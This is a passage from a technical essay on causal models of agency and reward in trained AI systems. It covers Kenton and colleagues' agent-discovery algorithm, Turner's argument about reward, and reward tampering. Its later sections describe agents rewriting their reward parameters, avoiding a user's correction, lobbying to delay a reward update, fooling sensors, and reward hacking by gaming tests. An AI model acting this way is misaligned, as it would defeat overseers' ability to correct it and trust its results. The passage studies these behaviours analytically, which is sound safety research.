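These two failures need several agents, but the choice of variables affects the labels in every diagram. Suppose a modeller records the mouse's choice $D$ and position $X$ but leaves out the cheese, which is usually on the right ($q = 0.9$). Lowering $p$ from 0.75 to 0.25 still makes the mouse switch from right to left, so the algorithm draws an arrow $\tilde X \to \tilde D$. Position has no children in this model, so the arrow passes the first check automatically. For the second check, the modeller compares only settings in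 which the mouse's choice doesn't affect its position, such as always putting it on the left or always on the right. The mouse has no reason to adapt to these settings, so the response disappears, the arrow is terminal, and Algorithm 2 labels the mouse's position as the utility.

This is a reasonable description as long as the cheese stays where it usually is. The right-hand square gives the mouse a 0.9 chance of cheese and the left-hand square a 0.1 chance, and the mouse acts as if those numbers were the utilities of the two squares. If someone moves the cheese to the left, the numbers swap and the mouse starts going left. A modeller who has left the cheese out of the model can't explain this change. They also can't tell this mouse from one that simply likes the right-hand square, because both respond to the ice in the same way.

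In general, if we leave a utility out of the model, the algorithm labels its parents as utilities, and if we leave out a decision, it labels its children as decisions. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a designer whose blueprint determines how a thermometer turns out, which in turn determines whether its readings are correct. With all three variables in the model, the blueprint is the decision, the thermometer is a chance variable and correctness is the utility. Without the blueprint, the algorithm labels the thermometer as a decision, because the designer would have produced a different one for a different temperature scale. Without correctness, it labels the thermometer as a utility, because the designer draws whichever blueprint will produce the right kind of thermometer.

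The abstract of the 2022 paper doesn't mention this dependence, but *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) adds that the algorithm discovers agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions". In the forum discussion, Kenton expected that merging variables wouldn't change whether a system contains any agents, although it can change how many there are and which variables are utilities. Kenton had no proof of this, and the paper warns that merging variables may affect whether the algorithm finds agents.

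### What comes after the reward

Models of training usually end with the reward. In a model of one episode of the vacuum robot's training, the reward $R$ has no children. Retraining with a different reward program produces a different policy, but not if the robot's actions have no effect. The test therefore labels $R$ as the utility.

Now suppose we add $W$, the robot's weights after the update that follows the episode, and draw an arrow $R \to W$. For the first check, we cut $R$ off from $W$ by making the updates ignore the reward. Retraining then produces the same policy whatever the reward program computes, because the reward shaped the policy only through the updates. $R$ fails the check, so the test labels it a chance variable. The test labels $W$ a utility variable instead, because the policy still responds to changes in how the weights depend on the reward, such as reversing the direction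 of every update.

Calling the updated weights a utility is odd because they are also the robot's policy in the next episode. The model now contains the same thing twice, as a mechanism and as an object-level variable, and Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to be clear about which they mean. If we treat events within an episode as object-level and anything that changes between episodes as a mechanism, the updates stay out of the object-level graph and the reward is labelled the utility, but only because we chose to end the model there.

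Whether the causal model includes the updated weights would matter for a network that had a goal of its own and tried to earn high reward to keep training from changing that goal. In a causal model that ends with the reward, the network would seem to want reward for its own sake. With the updated weights included, we could tell the network that the updates will ignore its rewards and see whether it still tries to earn them.

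### Utilities as functions

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, object to drawing utilities as nodes. They imagine two agents, one who wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and one who wants as few as possible. If there are $N$ bicycles, one utility node has the value $N$ and the other has the value $-N$. It should be possible to intervene on one node while the other stays fixed, but the link between these two values is logical, not causal, so neither can change alone. Algorithm 1 has to try every combination of values for the variables it holds fixed, and most combinations of these two are logically impossible. Kenton and colleagues themselves advise against including variables whose values can rule each other out.

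The objection seems weaker for some utilities of a trained system than for others. The computed reward is a number in a computer's memory, and a program bug or an intruder can change it without changing the floor, so it is reasonable to give it its own node. The designers' goal of a clean floor is a way of valuing the floor, not a separate thing that the floor causes. The same may be true of whatever the finished network pursues.

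Jørgensen and colleagues define a utility as a function that assigns a number to each combination of variable values in the graph. A policy belongs to an agent with that utility function if it is a best response however we set the other mechanisms. Since any policy is a best response for a constant function, they call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings. The mouse passes this test for the function that is 1 when it gets the cheese, but fails for the function that is 1 when it is in the right-hand square, because it goes left when we move the cheese.

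Functions solve the problem with the bicycles. They also allow the vacuum robot and its owner to have the same utility without becoming one agent, because the definition applies to each policy separately. But someone has to propose the function, whereas Algorithm 2 picks out the utility from a list of variables. A function also has no mechanism of its own, so the graph can't represent a change in preferences. Jørgensen and colleagues face this problem in an example where the citizens of several countries vote on how much to pollute. They add an explicit node for the citizens' utilities to model a tax or a campaign that makes pollution less attractive. Engineers who change the reward program between training runs would need a similar node.

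### Tying the utility function to the graph

A utility function can depend on the variables in any way, so we need a way to tell which functions fit a given causal graph. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (Vassend, July 2026) proposes one by adapting the causal Markov condition, a basic principle of causal modelling. Under that condition, once we know a variable's direct causes, only its effects can help us predict it better. The paper reverses the direction for utilities, on the grounds that causes get value from their effects.

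Vassend defines the value that $x$ adds when we already have $y$ as

$$u(x \mid y) = u(x, y) - u(y)$$

The condition is that once we fix a variable's children, the value the variable adds doesn't depend on anything else, except possibly its ancestors. For example, an antibiotic may relieve a patient's symptoms or cause an adverse reaction, and some patients have a risk factor for the reaction. The risk factor matters when we decide whether to give the antibiotic. But once we assume that symptoms improved and there was no reaction, the risk factor makes no further difference to the value of having given the antibiotic.

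If the condition holds, the utility of all the variables together is a sum with one term per variable:

$$u(V_1, \dots, V_n) = \sum_i u(V_i \mid \mathrm{Ch}(V_i))$$

where $\mathrm{Ch}(V_i)$ stands for the children of $V_i$. Vassend uses this sum as a recipe for drawing influence diagrams. Every variable whose term isn't always zero gets a diamond, with arrows into it from that variable and its children. The mouse has one term for getting the cheese, one for its position given whether it got the cheese, and one for its choice given its position. If it cares only about cheese, the last two are zero, and the recipe produces a single diamond attached to the cheese.

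The condition applies only if the graph includes every common effect of its variables. Suppose a model contains the mouse's position and the location of the cheese but leaves out whether the mouse gets it. Neither variable causes the other, and the graph shows no common effect, so the condition implies that the value of being on the right doesn't depend on where the cheese is. In fact it does, and a modeller who knew the mouse's preferences could infer from this mismatch that something downstream is missing. The model that contains only the mouse's choice and position would show no such mismatch.

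Vassend presents the condition as a standard for rational preferences and supports it with assumptions, including that an intervention's value depends only on what it causes. A trained network need not meet this standard. The recipe also requires a list of the variables that matter for their own sake, which is what Kenton and colleagues are trying to discover. The condition could still help with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. Many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, and Vassend suggests ruling out those that don't fit the causal graph.

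### The boundary between mechanisms and other variables

Every test that changes mechanisms requires someone to specify which variables are mechanisms. MacDermott and colleagues point out that this choice can decide the result. The algorithms find an agent in the mouse example when we draw it with mechanism variables, but not when we draw it as an ordinary causal graph, although the two graphs describe essentially the same system. This is one reason MacDermott and colleagues define their own measure of goal-directedness on ordinary graphs.

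Roman Leventov made a broader criticism in a comment on the forum post by Kenton and colleagues. Leventov argued that object-level variables are just the ones the modeller happened to put in the object-level graph. In one of the paper's examples, a recommender system uses a model of the user's opinions. The paper draws this model as an object-level variable, but Leventov considered it a mechanism. Leventov also objected to the assumption that mechanisms stay fixed within an episode, because people can change their policy in response to a single event, and others who know this will take it into account.

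Everitt's appeal to repeated games works for a mouse that learns only from previous episodes, as Kenton and colleagues stipulate. For an agent that can change its plans during an episode, we could count the whole rule that maps observations to actions as the policy. A language model that reads an error message and tries something else would then be following the same policy throughout, with the message as one of its observations. This answers Leventov's objection about single events, but the modeller must still decide where an episode begins and ends.

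Everitt also qualified the remark that practical algorithms are almost irrelevant, after someone pointed out in a reply how often the paper mentions experiments and empirical data. Everitt wrote that it does matter whether someone could run the experiment in principle, because this grounds our thinking about agents even when nobody can run it in practice.

### Strength and causal knowledge

Carey concedes that even a correctly labelled diagram shows only that an incentive may exist, not how strong it is. The vacuum robot that can fool its dirt sensor by parking against a wall has the same graph whether the trick works every time or once in a thousand attempts, but it is likely to keep parking there only if the trick usually works.

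The strength of an instrumental control incentive is hard to measure because the definition refers to the reward the robot would get if it drove left but the floor ended up as if it had driven right. The robot can't drive both ways in the same episode, so we can't observe this combination directly in any experiment. Carey concludes that researchers will need either extra assumptions about which variables are independent or new definitions that are easier to test.

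Carey also suggests that few experiments have used these concepts because designers often lack the causal knowledge to apply them. For example, a company that wants to stop a recommender system from manipulating its users' preferences could train it to ignore the effect of its recommendations on those preferences, but this requires access to the system's causal model of that effect. The company could also train it to serve the preferences users would have developed without the system, but this requires knowing how those preferences would develop. Most leading AI systems didn't use explicit causal models when Carey wrote in 2024, and data about users can be expensive.

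The theorem that sufficiently robust agents must have learned a causal model of their environment is a partial reply, since designers might be able to extract and use that model. Carey gives several reasons for caution. Real systems can't cope with every possible change to their environment, so they don't need a complete model. Whatever they have learned may be spread over millions of weights and hard to read. The theorem also covers only the effects of interventions, not the impossible combinations in the definition of an incentive. Carey therefore recommends testing whether leading systems contain causal models at all, as researchers have begun to do with networks that play chess and Othello.

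## The training process and the frozen network

A thermostat switches on the heater when a room gets cold. If someone replaces the heater with a unit that cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on and make the room colder. Because the thermostat doesn't adapt to the change, it isn't an agent under the definition of Kenton and colleagues. But if its designers had known about the cooling unit, they would probably have built the thermostat to switch on when the room gets warm. The thermostat is therefore part of an agent if we include the process that created it.

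This is also why Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent but generally not the frozen policy. They grant that having to consider how a system came about may seem inconvenient, but they think simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

When someone labels a variable as the utility of a trained network, we need to ask whether they mean the training process or the frozen network. Suppose engineers reverse the vacuum robot's reward program, so that it gives 1 if either room is still dirty and 0 if both are clean. If they retrain the robot with the new program, it learns to stay away from the dirt. But a robot that is already trained keeps cleaning after they install the program, and receives an average reward of only 0.1, from the times when cleaning fails.

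On the repeated-game reading, only the retraining counts as a mechanism intervention, because the finished robot can't adapt to the new program. The retraining result shows that reward is a utility of the training process, but not whether the robot in a customer's living room pursues reward or anything else.

### The policy gradient with two actions

A small example shows how training responds to reward. In a policy gradient method, the network takes an action $a$ in state $s$ and receives a reward $r$. Training then changes the weights by

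$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s; \theta)$$

The gradient gives the direction that makes the chosen action more probable, and the reward scales the step. The sign is plus because the weights now move towards higher expected reward instead of lower loss. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) analyses a version that replaces $r$ with the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average. This replacement leaves the expected update unchanged.

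Suppose the network has a single weight $\theta$ and two actions. It takes action 1 with probability $p = \sigma(\theta) = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and action 0 otherwise. Action 1 earns $r_1$ and action 0 earns $r_0$. The gradient of $\log p$ is $1-p$, and the gradient of $\log(1-p)$ is $-p$. If we weight the two possible updates by how often they happen, the expected gradient is

$$p \cdot r_1(1-p) + (1-p) \cdot r_0(-p) = p(1-p)(r_1 - r_0)$$

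Training starts at $p = 0.5$, with rewards of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 0. The initial expected gradient is 0.25. With a step size of 1, the first average step raises $p$ to 0.56, and $p$ passes 0.9 after thirteen steps. If we swap the rewards before training, the initial expected gradient is $-0.25$, and $p$ falls below 0.1 after thirteen steps.

The policy responds to the reward program, and the reward has no further effects in this model, so the arrow from the reward's mechanism to the policy passes the first check for a terminal arrow. For the second check, we give both actions the same reward. The gradient is then zero whatever that reward is, so the policy no longer responds to the reward program. The test therefore labels the reward as a utility of the training process.

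If we freeze the weights at $p = 0.9$ and then swap the rewards, the policy doesn't change, because no update follows. The network still takes action 1 nine times in ten, so its average reward drops from 0.9 to 0.1.

### When training barely responds

The correctness theorem assumes that every agent plays a best response. In the two-action example, the best response is always to take action 1 if $r_1$ is even slightly larger than $r_0$. Gradient training moves toward this policy gradually, at a speed that depends on the size of the difference and, through the factor $p(1-p)$, on the current policy.

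Suppose a network takes action 1 with probability $p = 0.0001$, and we reward action 1. The expected gradient is about 0.0001, which is 2,500 times smaller than at $p = 0.5$. With a step size of 1, raising $p$ to 0.5 takes about 10,000 steps along the expected gradient. If an experimenter trains for only 1,000 steps, $p$ ends at about 0.00011 with the reward on action 1 and about 0.00009 with the reward on action 0. The two policies look the same, so the experimenter draws no arrow and misses a real utility of the training process.

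Actual training is less smooth than these averages because it learns only from actions the network takes. With rewards of 1 and 0, only episodes with action 1 can change the weight. A run of 1,000 episodes has about a 90% chance of containing none, in which case the weight doesn't change.

The result also depends on where retraining starts. Two runs that start from $p = 0.5$ would soon diverge. Retraining a language model usually starts from a pretrained network, which has learned to predict large amounts of text and already makes some outputs extremely unlikely. An experimenter who starts from that network may never see a response that a different starting point would have revealed.

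Hennes and colleagues found the same slowness in a coin-matching game. One player wins a round by showing the same side as an opponent, who shows heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. The best fixed choice is to always show tails, which earns an average of 0.2 per round. A policy gradient learner fell short of this by an amount that grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. When they added a third action that always loses, the shortfall grew in proportion to the number of rounds.

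An older algorithm, Hedge, kept the shortfall constant. It adds each action's payoff to that action's score without multiplying by the action's probability. In the two-action example, this would raise $\theta$ by 1 at every step and take $p$ from 0.0001 to above one half in ten steps instead of 10,000. But Hedge requires the payoff of every possible action, whereas language model training provides rewards only for the answers the model wrote. Hennes and colleagues adapted the idea to neural networks with a one-line change to the policy gradient. So whether the test finds a utility can depend on the training algorithm.

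Language models have the same problem on a larger scale. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves that the expected gradient for an input is close to zero whenever the rewards of the model's outputs vary little, even if all the outputs are poor. In the two-action example with rewards of 1 and 0, the gradient $p(1-p)$ equals the variance of the reward. The result also covers PPO, a widely used policy gradient method. Optimizers that rescale the gradient of a whole batch don't solve the problem, because inputs with varied rewards still dominate the update.

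Training can bring this condition about by itself. The entropy of a policy measures how uncertain its choices are. For two actions it is

$$H = -p \log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

which is 0.69 at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.001 at $p = 0.0001$. According to *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025), entropy often drops rapidly when language models train on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model's attempts at a question become alike, and methods that compare attempts with each other have less to learn from. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) describes this collapse as a limit on the gradients available for further training. If engineers change the reward late in such a run, we should expect a weaker response than if they change it early. A missing response is good evidence against a utility only if the network tried the alternatives often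 enough to learn from them.

### How a frozen network can adapt

The claim that a frozen policy generally isn't an agent allows for exceptions, because some networks can adapt without any change to their weights by using what has happened so far as an input.

Suppose we train a network on episodes of ten rounds. Before each episode, a coin toss decides which of two actions gives a reward of 1 in every round. A network that doesn't receive its earlier results as inputs averages 5 per episode, whatever it does. But if the network receives its last action and reward as inputs, it can learn to repeat an action that was rewarded and switch after one that wasn't. This rule averages 0.5 in the first round and gets 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 9.5. If we freeze the weights and then change which action is rewarded, a network that follows this rule misses one reward and then switches.

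*Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) describes such networks as reinforcement learning algorithms in their own right. They are recurrent networks, which carry information forward from one input to the next, so they learn just by being run. Such a network approximates the best possible policy if it is flexible enough and training finds the global optimum.

Whether the frozen network now counts as an agent depends on how the modeller divides the ten rounds into episodes. If all ten rounds are one episode, the outcome of the coin toss is an object-level variable and the network follows the same policy throughout. If each round is its own episode, the payout rule is a mechanism and the network's choice adapts to it, so the model gives the frozen network a utility of its own.

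The frozen network's utility can differ from the reward used in training. The network in the example responds to a number in its input that happened to match the reward during training. Suppose that after training we connect this input to a faulty display that shows 1 for action 0 and 0 for action 1, whatever the reward program computes. The frozen network will settle on action 0. If we resumed training with the reward on action 1, the updates would push the network towards action 1. The training process's utility is therefore the computed reward, while the frozen network's utility is the displayed number.

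Large language models can use earlier rewards in a similar way. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) had a model attempt a task repeatedly, each time showing it all its earlier attempts and their numerical rewards. The responses improved as this record grew, even when the model itself had produced the rewards. They conclude that reinforcement learning can take place while a model is running.

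*Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) disputes this interpretation. It studies the same kind of set-up, in which a frozen model sees its past attempts and their rewards, and finds that the process is closer to learning from examples than to reinforcement learning. The difference matters for identifying a utility, and we could test for it by keeping the attempts in the record but reversing their rewards. A model trying to raise the reward should then change its behavior, whereas one copying the attempts should behave much as before.

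A frozen network might also adapt when someone tells it about a change. Kenton and colleagues point out that it is easy to tell a person about a change in the effects of their actions, and the same may be true of a language model. Suppose a language model steers the vacuum robot, and we tell it that the steering now works in reverse. If it then orders a right turn to go left, it has adapted without receiving a reward or changing its weights.

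We can then use statements to test whether the model is aiming for a clean floor or only for a certain reading from the dirt sensor. We tell the model that the sensor will give random readings, and see whether it still adapts to news about the steering. If it does, it isn't cleaning only for the reading. Unlike the repeated game with the mouse, this test requires the model to believe what we say.

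### Turner's argument about reward

If a frozen network can have its own utility, that utility may not be the reward used in training. In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that training on reward generally doesn't make reward the network's utility. Turner calls a system a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. By this definition, a system can be a reward optimizer without explicitly representing reward.

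Turner argues that reward triggers training updates that shape the network's computations, whereas a utility function measures how good an outcome is. The two-action formula supports this distinction. Multiplying both rewards by ten gives someone who maximises expected reward no reason to change their choice, but it raises the gradient at $p = 0.5$ from 0.25 to 2.5, so the same training step has ten times the effect. Turner also mentions reward shaping, in which engineers reward intermediate steps to make a task easier to learn, without necessarily valuing those steps for themselves.

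This doesn't refute the label that Kenton and colleagues would give the reward. They test whether retraining with a changed reward program changes the policy, and it does. The label is a claim about what the training process tends to increase, not about what the engineers value or what the finished network will pursue.

Turner also predicts that trained networks won't primarily value their reward. Suppose a person rewards a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. The robot is processing information about trash and bins when it earns these rewards, so training strengthens the computations that find trash and put it away. If the robot later works out that the button causes the training updates, that knowledge alone gives it no reason to press the button, because training has strengthened its pursuit of clean floors rather than button presses.

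In Turner's view, theorems that guarantee convergence to a reward-maximising policy don't change this, because they assume that the system explores thoroughly. A robot that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. The factor $p(1-p)$ reflects the same dependence on exploration, since training can't reinforce an action that the network never takes.

A rare action can still matter if its reward is large. Suppose the robot presses its own button with probability 0.0001, each press gives a reward of 100, and the step size is 0.1. A single press would add about 10 to $\theta$ and raise the probability of another press to about 69%. Many training methods limit the size of each update, but they would still raise this probability. Turner proposes keeping the button out of reach until the system understands what pressing it would do. A robot that values clean floors could then foresee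 that pressing the button would give it a different goal and leave the floors dirty, so it would avoid the button.

Turner argues that selecting networks for high reward need not produce networks that seek reward, since evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that aim to maximise it. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies reward. If a network earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for reaching red objects.

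Turner expects some trained systems to care about reward as a weaker, secondary value, much as some people care about pleasure. A note added in 2023 limits the essay's claims to policy gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment. In the original text, Turner also acknowledged not having analysed how pretraining a language model before reinforcement learning would change the starting point.

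### Selection, planners and researchers

Paul Christiano objected in the comments on the essay that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will do better by choosing whatever it expects to earn reward than by trying to complete the task. Gradient descent should therefore favour reward-seeking over time. He doubted that exploration would prevent this, because no practical reward function rewards exactly the right behaviour. Ordinary training will therefore include cases in which completing the task doesn't earn the most reward.

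Lukas Finnveden gave the example of training on human ratings, where a system could almost always do slightly better by working out which action the human will rate highest. Steve Byrnes replied that other pressures could outweigh a slight advantage, such as regularisation, which favours some sets of weights over others regardless of reward. If seeking reward earns 0.01 more per episode than doing the task, the two-action formula gives a gradient of 0.0025 at $p = 0.5$, a hundredth of its value in the first example. This is small, but it may matter over the many steps of a long training run.

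Byrnes also imagined a system that learns to value the task early, while the task and the reward still coincide. By the time it meets cases where they diverge, it may understand its situation well enough to avoid experiences that would change its goal. Byrnes would therefore say only that a trained system won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward. This claim is easier to defend than Turner's prediction because the outcome depends on when the task and the reward diverge and what the system has learned by then.

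This exchange concerns how training shapes the network, but its conclusion is about the network itself. In another exchange in the comments, Chris van Merwijk, who co-wrote the 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization*, said that the paper already distinguished the objective used in training from the objective of the trained network. Turner answered that the paper still called reward an objective. Van Merwijk considered this a matter of terminology, because the paper's account of deceptive networks makes sense only if reward works by reinforcing computations that already exist.

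Planning systems are a harder case for Turner. A planner predicts the results of several plans and takes the one with the best prediction. If it scores plans by predicted reward, it pursues reward while it runs, whatever happened in training. Turner accepts this for AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward by definition, but considers AIXI a poor guide to real systems.

Game programs such as AlphaZero lie in between, because they search through possible moves and use a network to evaluate the resulting positions. Turner doesn't expect such systems to optimise reward, and suggests that the key question is how much of the computation comes from search at run time. One objection is that search corrects the network. A network might overrate captured pieces, but a program whose search reaches the end of the game pursues the result, so it will give up a piece to win. A program with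 a shallow search still pursues the network's estimates.

Limiting the claim to training methods without a model of the environment doesn't exclude planners either, because such a method can produce a network that plans. A policy gradient could have trained even the simple network in the ten-round game, which adapts to rewards after we freeze it. A network can therefore compute something different from the algorithm that trained it. We also can't conclude that a planner pursues reward, because its learned estimates may lead it towards something else.

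In the comments, Turner argued that an agent that has learned to look for raspberries might avoid a much more rewarding blueberry within its reach, because eating it would change what the agent looks for. Jacob Cannell replied that an agent able to predict this change could also predict the higher reward, and would normally go for the blueberry. Their disagreement is about how the agent scores the futures it predicts. If it scores them by reward, it takes the blueberry, but if it scores them by the raspberries it gets, it has a reason not to.

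Researchers who design training processes test many reinforcement learning methods, keep those that earn high rewards and drop the rest. Like the designers of the thermostat, they would choose differently if the reward on their benchmarks changed. Reward is therefore a utility of the research process as a whole. This selection makes the surviving methods more likely to produce networks that earn high reward on similar tasks. But a network that reaches the red goal may earn the same score as one that seeks reward, so the researchers would keep the method that produced either.

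### Reward hacking and the 2025 answer

By 2025, language models often earned high rewards in ways their designers hadn't intended, and people asked Turner whether this showed that reward was the optimization target after all. In December 2025, Turner answered that the term "reward hacking" covers two kinds of behaviour. In specification gaming, a system finds an unintended way to produce a high-scoring output, such as a program that contains the expected test answers instead of computing them. In reward optimization, a system tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by rewriting the reward function to always return the largest possible number. Turner considered nearly all the reward hacking observed by then to be specification gaming, which the 2022 essay hadn't ruled out.

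Turner still held that reward isn't by definition the target and that reward functions in realistic settings don't represent goals. The first point addresses a mistake about which system is maximising. When a textbook defines reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a numerical signal, it describes the purpose of the training process, which the finished network doesn't necessarily share. Turner also judged that the evidence so far supported the 2022 prediction that networks would not primarily pursue reward, citing an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which a model almost never altered its own reward function.

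But Turner withdrew one of the original arguments, that reward-seeking would have to develop early in training, when a system has no concept of reward. That may be true of a robot that starts with random weights. A language model, however, is trained on text about reward and reward-seeking before reinforcement learning begins. It may already produce thoughts about reward, and reinforcement learning can strengthen them if they lead to higher-scoring actions.

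For this reason, Turner now thinks reward optimization is more likely than he did in 2022. Models may also have learned from their training text that clever AI systems seek reward, and may come to act out this stereotype. Engineers could also produce a reward optimizer on purpose, since it seems easy to instruct or train a language model to put reward first. Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce one without such encouragement.

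It is hard to tell from a model's written reasoning whether this has happened. If a model writes that it should do something to get a higher reward, it may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating a phrase that AI systems use in its training text. It may also want reward as a means to another goal, or value reward for itself. Turner says nobody yet knows how to reliably distinguish these explanations, because different motives can lead to the same behaviour.

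Turner specified what would falsify the prediction. A published study would have to show a system that, in a variety of settings, chooses reward without task completion over task completion without reward more than 70% of the time. This preference would have to come from standard training, without instructions or demonstrations that encourage reward-seeking. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself. A separate prediction concerns whether the behaviour could arise from reinforcement learning alone, for example in a model that had not been trained on text about AI.

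The requirement about the signal may be difficult to apply. Suppose engineers reward a model for writing a fast program, and the model changes the timer so that every program appears to take no time. This is reward tampering if the timer is part of the reward mechanism, but it looks more like specification gaming if the timer only supplies information to the reward program, like the robot's dirt sensor.

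## What counts as the reward signal

Whether changing the timer counts as reward tampering depends on where the reward mechanism begins. In *Reward Tampering*, Everitt and colleagues argue that a plain description of the environment can't settle this. Someone also has to specify which part of the environment is the implemented reward function (the program that computes the reward) and what the designers assume about it, such as that the system won't edit its source code.

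In the vacuum robot's training, the signal passes through several stages on its way to the weights. The robot's action $A$ changes the floor $S'$, and the dirt sensor turns the condition of the floor into a reading $O$. The reward program, whose settings we can call $\Theta^R$, turns the reading into a number $R$. The training code then converts $R$ into a multiplier $M$, for instance by subtracting an average, and uses it to scale the update:

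$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, M\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s; \theta)$$

We could place the utility node at almost any of these stages. The later we place it, the more things the robot could gain by influencing:

| Utility node | What the robot could gain by influencing |
|---|---|
| Condition of the floor, $S'$ | the floor |
| Sensor reading, $O$ | the floor and the sensor |
| Computed reward, $R$ | the floor, the sensor and the program's settings |
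| Multiplier, $M$ | all of these, and anything else that enters the calculation of $M$ |

The settings have no row of their own because they determine what earns reward and aren't a quantity anyone could increase. A system that maximises $R$ could gain by changing the timer, whether the timer is part of the program or only supplies information to it.

### A reward function that can change

Most diagrams of training leave the reward program's settings out, which amounts to assuming that nothing the system does can alter them. Everitt and colleagues make them variables. In their example, an agent moves around a grid and pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds there and no rocks. Two parameters determine what each object earns at time $t$:

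$$R_t = \Theta^R_{\text{diamond},t} \cdot (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta^R_{\text{rock},t} \cdot (\text{rocks in goal area})$$

Because of a design mistake, the program initially rewards rocks instead of diamonds. If the agent passes a certain square, a user corrects the parameters to $+1$ for diamonds and $-1$ for rocks. The grid also has a square for each parameter, and stepping on it switches that parameter between $-1$ and $+1$.

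The diagram has a node $\Theta^R_t$ for the parameters at each time step. The agent's first action can change the next parameters, which help determine the next reward, so there is a path $A_1 \to \Theta^R_2 \to R_2$. An agent that maximises the reward it will observe may therefore have an incentive to alter the parameters. In the grid, the optimal such agent sets both parameters to $+1$ and then collects rocks as well as diamonds. The incentive would disappear if the program already gave the maximum reward in every state.

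Everitt and colleagues compare this agent with one that judges future states by its current reward function, a design they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber. At time $k$, the two agents maximise different sums:

$$\text{observed reward: } \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta^R_t) \qquad\qquad \text{current reward function: } \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta^R_k)$$

The only difference is the subscript on $\Theta^R$. The parameters $\Theta^R_k$ are already fixed when the agent acts at time $k$, so its action cannot change how it evaluates the future.

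An agent that evaluates future outcomes with its current reward parameters may still have an incentive to influence later parameters, because they will guide its later actions. If the agent takes this into account, the causal model includes the path $A_1 \to \Theta^R_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$, where $R_3$ is the reward under the current parameters. The agent's best plan is to keep the parameters as they are. In the grid, it avoids both the user and the parameter squares and keeps gathering rocks. It has no incentive to raise its reward by rewriting the program, but it also won't let anyone correct the mistake.

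The agent can instead plan as if it would choose all its later actions using its current parameters, even though this is false. Its planning then leaves out the path through $A_2$, so it has no reason to influence the parameters. It neither avoids the user nor touches the parameter squares, so the user corrects it and it gathers diamonds.

These results assume a graph in which the parameters affect the world only through the agent's choices. If other people can read an agent's reward function, for example, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate. The results also assume that the reward for a state doesn't depend on the parameters' values at that moment. An agent that took its later parameters into account could have a further reason to change them if the user's reaction would reveal something useful.

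Judging by the current reward function doesn't stop the agent from tampering with the program's inputs. In another version of the grid, the agent sees only four squares, and the program counts the diamonds that appear in the agent's view of the goal area. The agent can stick pictures of diamonds on its camera lens. This doesn't change the program's parameters, so the current reward function gives the pictures the same reward as real diamonds.

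One remedy, which Everitt and colleagues credit to Bill Hibbard, is to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. An agent that stuck the pictures on the lens can still track where the diamonds are. But the program that computes the reward must read those beliefs correctly. Suppose a predictive model stores 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as $(0.9, 0.1)$, and after more training stores the same confidence as $(0.1, 0.9)$. A program that kept reading the numbers the old way would reward the opposite behaviour.

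When a network is trained by policy gradient, the actions that training reinforces depend on which copy of the reward program scores each episode. If the running program does, rewriting it during the episode produces high rewards, and training reinforces the actions that rewrote it. Engineers could instead record the episode and score the recording with a copy of the program they saved beforehand. Rewriting the running program would then not increase the reward, although tampering with the recording still might.

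### Lobbying against an update

Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, simulated an agent that can delay changes to its reward function. The agent runs a car factory for 25 rounds. At first, each petrol car gives a reward of 2 and each electric car gives a reward of 1. After the sixth round, people normally update the function so that each petrol car gives a reward of $-2$. In each round, the agent can build ten petrol cars, build ten electric cars, or build nine petrol cars and use its remaining resources to lobby, which delays the update by $L$ rounds.

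The agent gives up one petrol car, worth 2, for each round of lobbying. Each extra round before the update is worth about 10, because the factory earns 20 from petrol cars instead of 10 from electric ones. With $L = 0.4$, the agent gains about 4 and loses 2 from a round of lobbying, and in simulation it lobbies repeatedly. It never lobbies when $L = 0$, and when $L = 2$ it lobbies so effectively that the update never happens.

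Holtman then adds a balancing term to the reward. When people change the function, this term gives the agent the difference between the utility it could have expected under the old function and what it can expect under the new one. With this term, the agent builds petrol cars for six rounds, then accepts the update and switches to electric cars, whatever the value of $L$. Holtman proves that such an agent always acts as if its current function will never change.

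Changing $L$ is a mechanism intervention that changes the original agent's policy but not the balanced agent's. This doesn't make the update a utility, because the timing matters to the original agent only because of the rewards that follow.

The balanced agent behaves like the one in the grid that ignores future changes to its parameters, but the two designs put the utility in different places. Everitt and colleagues give the agent a new objective whenever the parameters change. Holtman gives the agent a single permanent objective, which treats the replaceable reward function as data and includes the compensation. An observer couldn't tell from behaviour alone which diagram the designer had used.

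### Adding a constant

Once the program has output a reward, the training code usually processes it further, and some changes to the reward make no difference to the result. Subtracting the same number $b$, called a baseline, from every reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The baseline's contribution is

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s) = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

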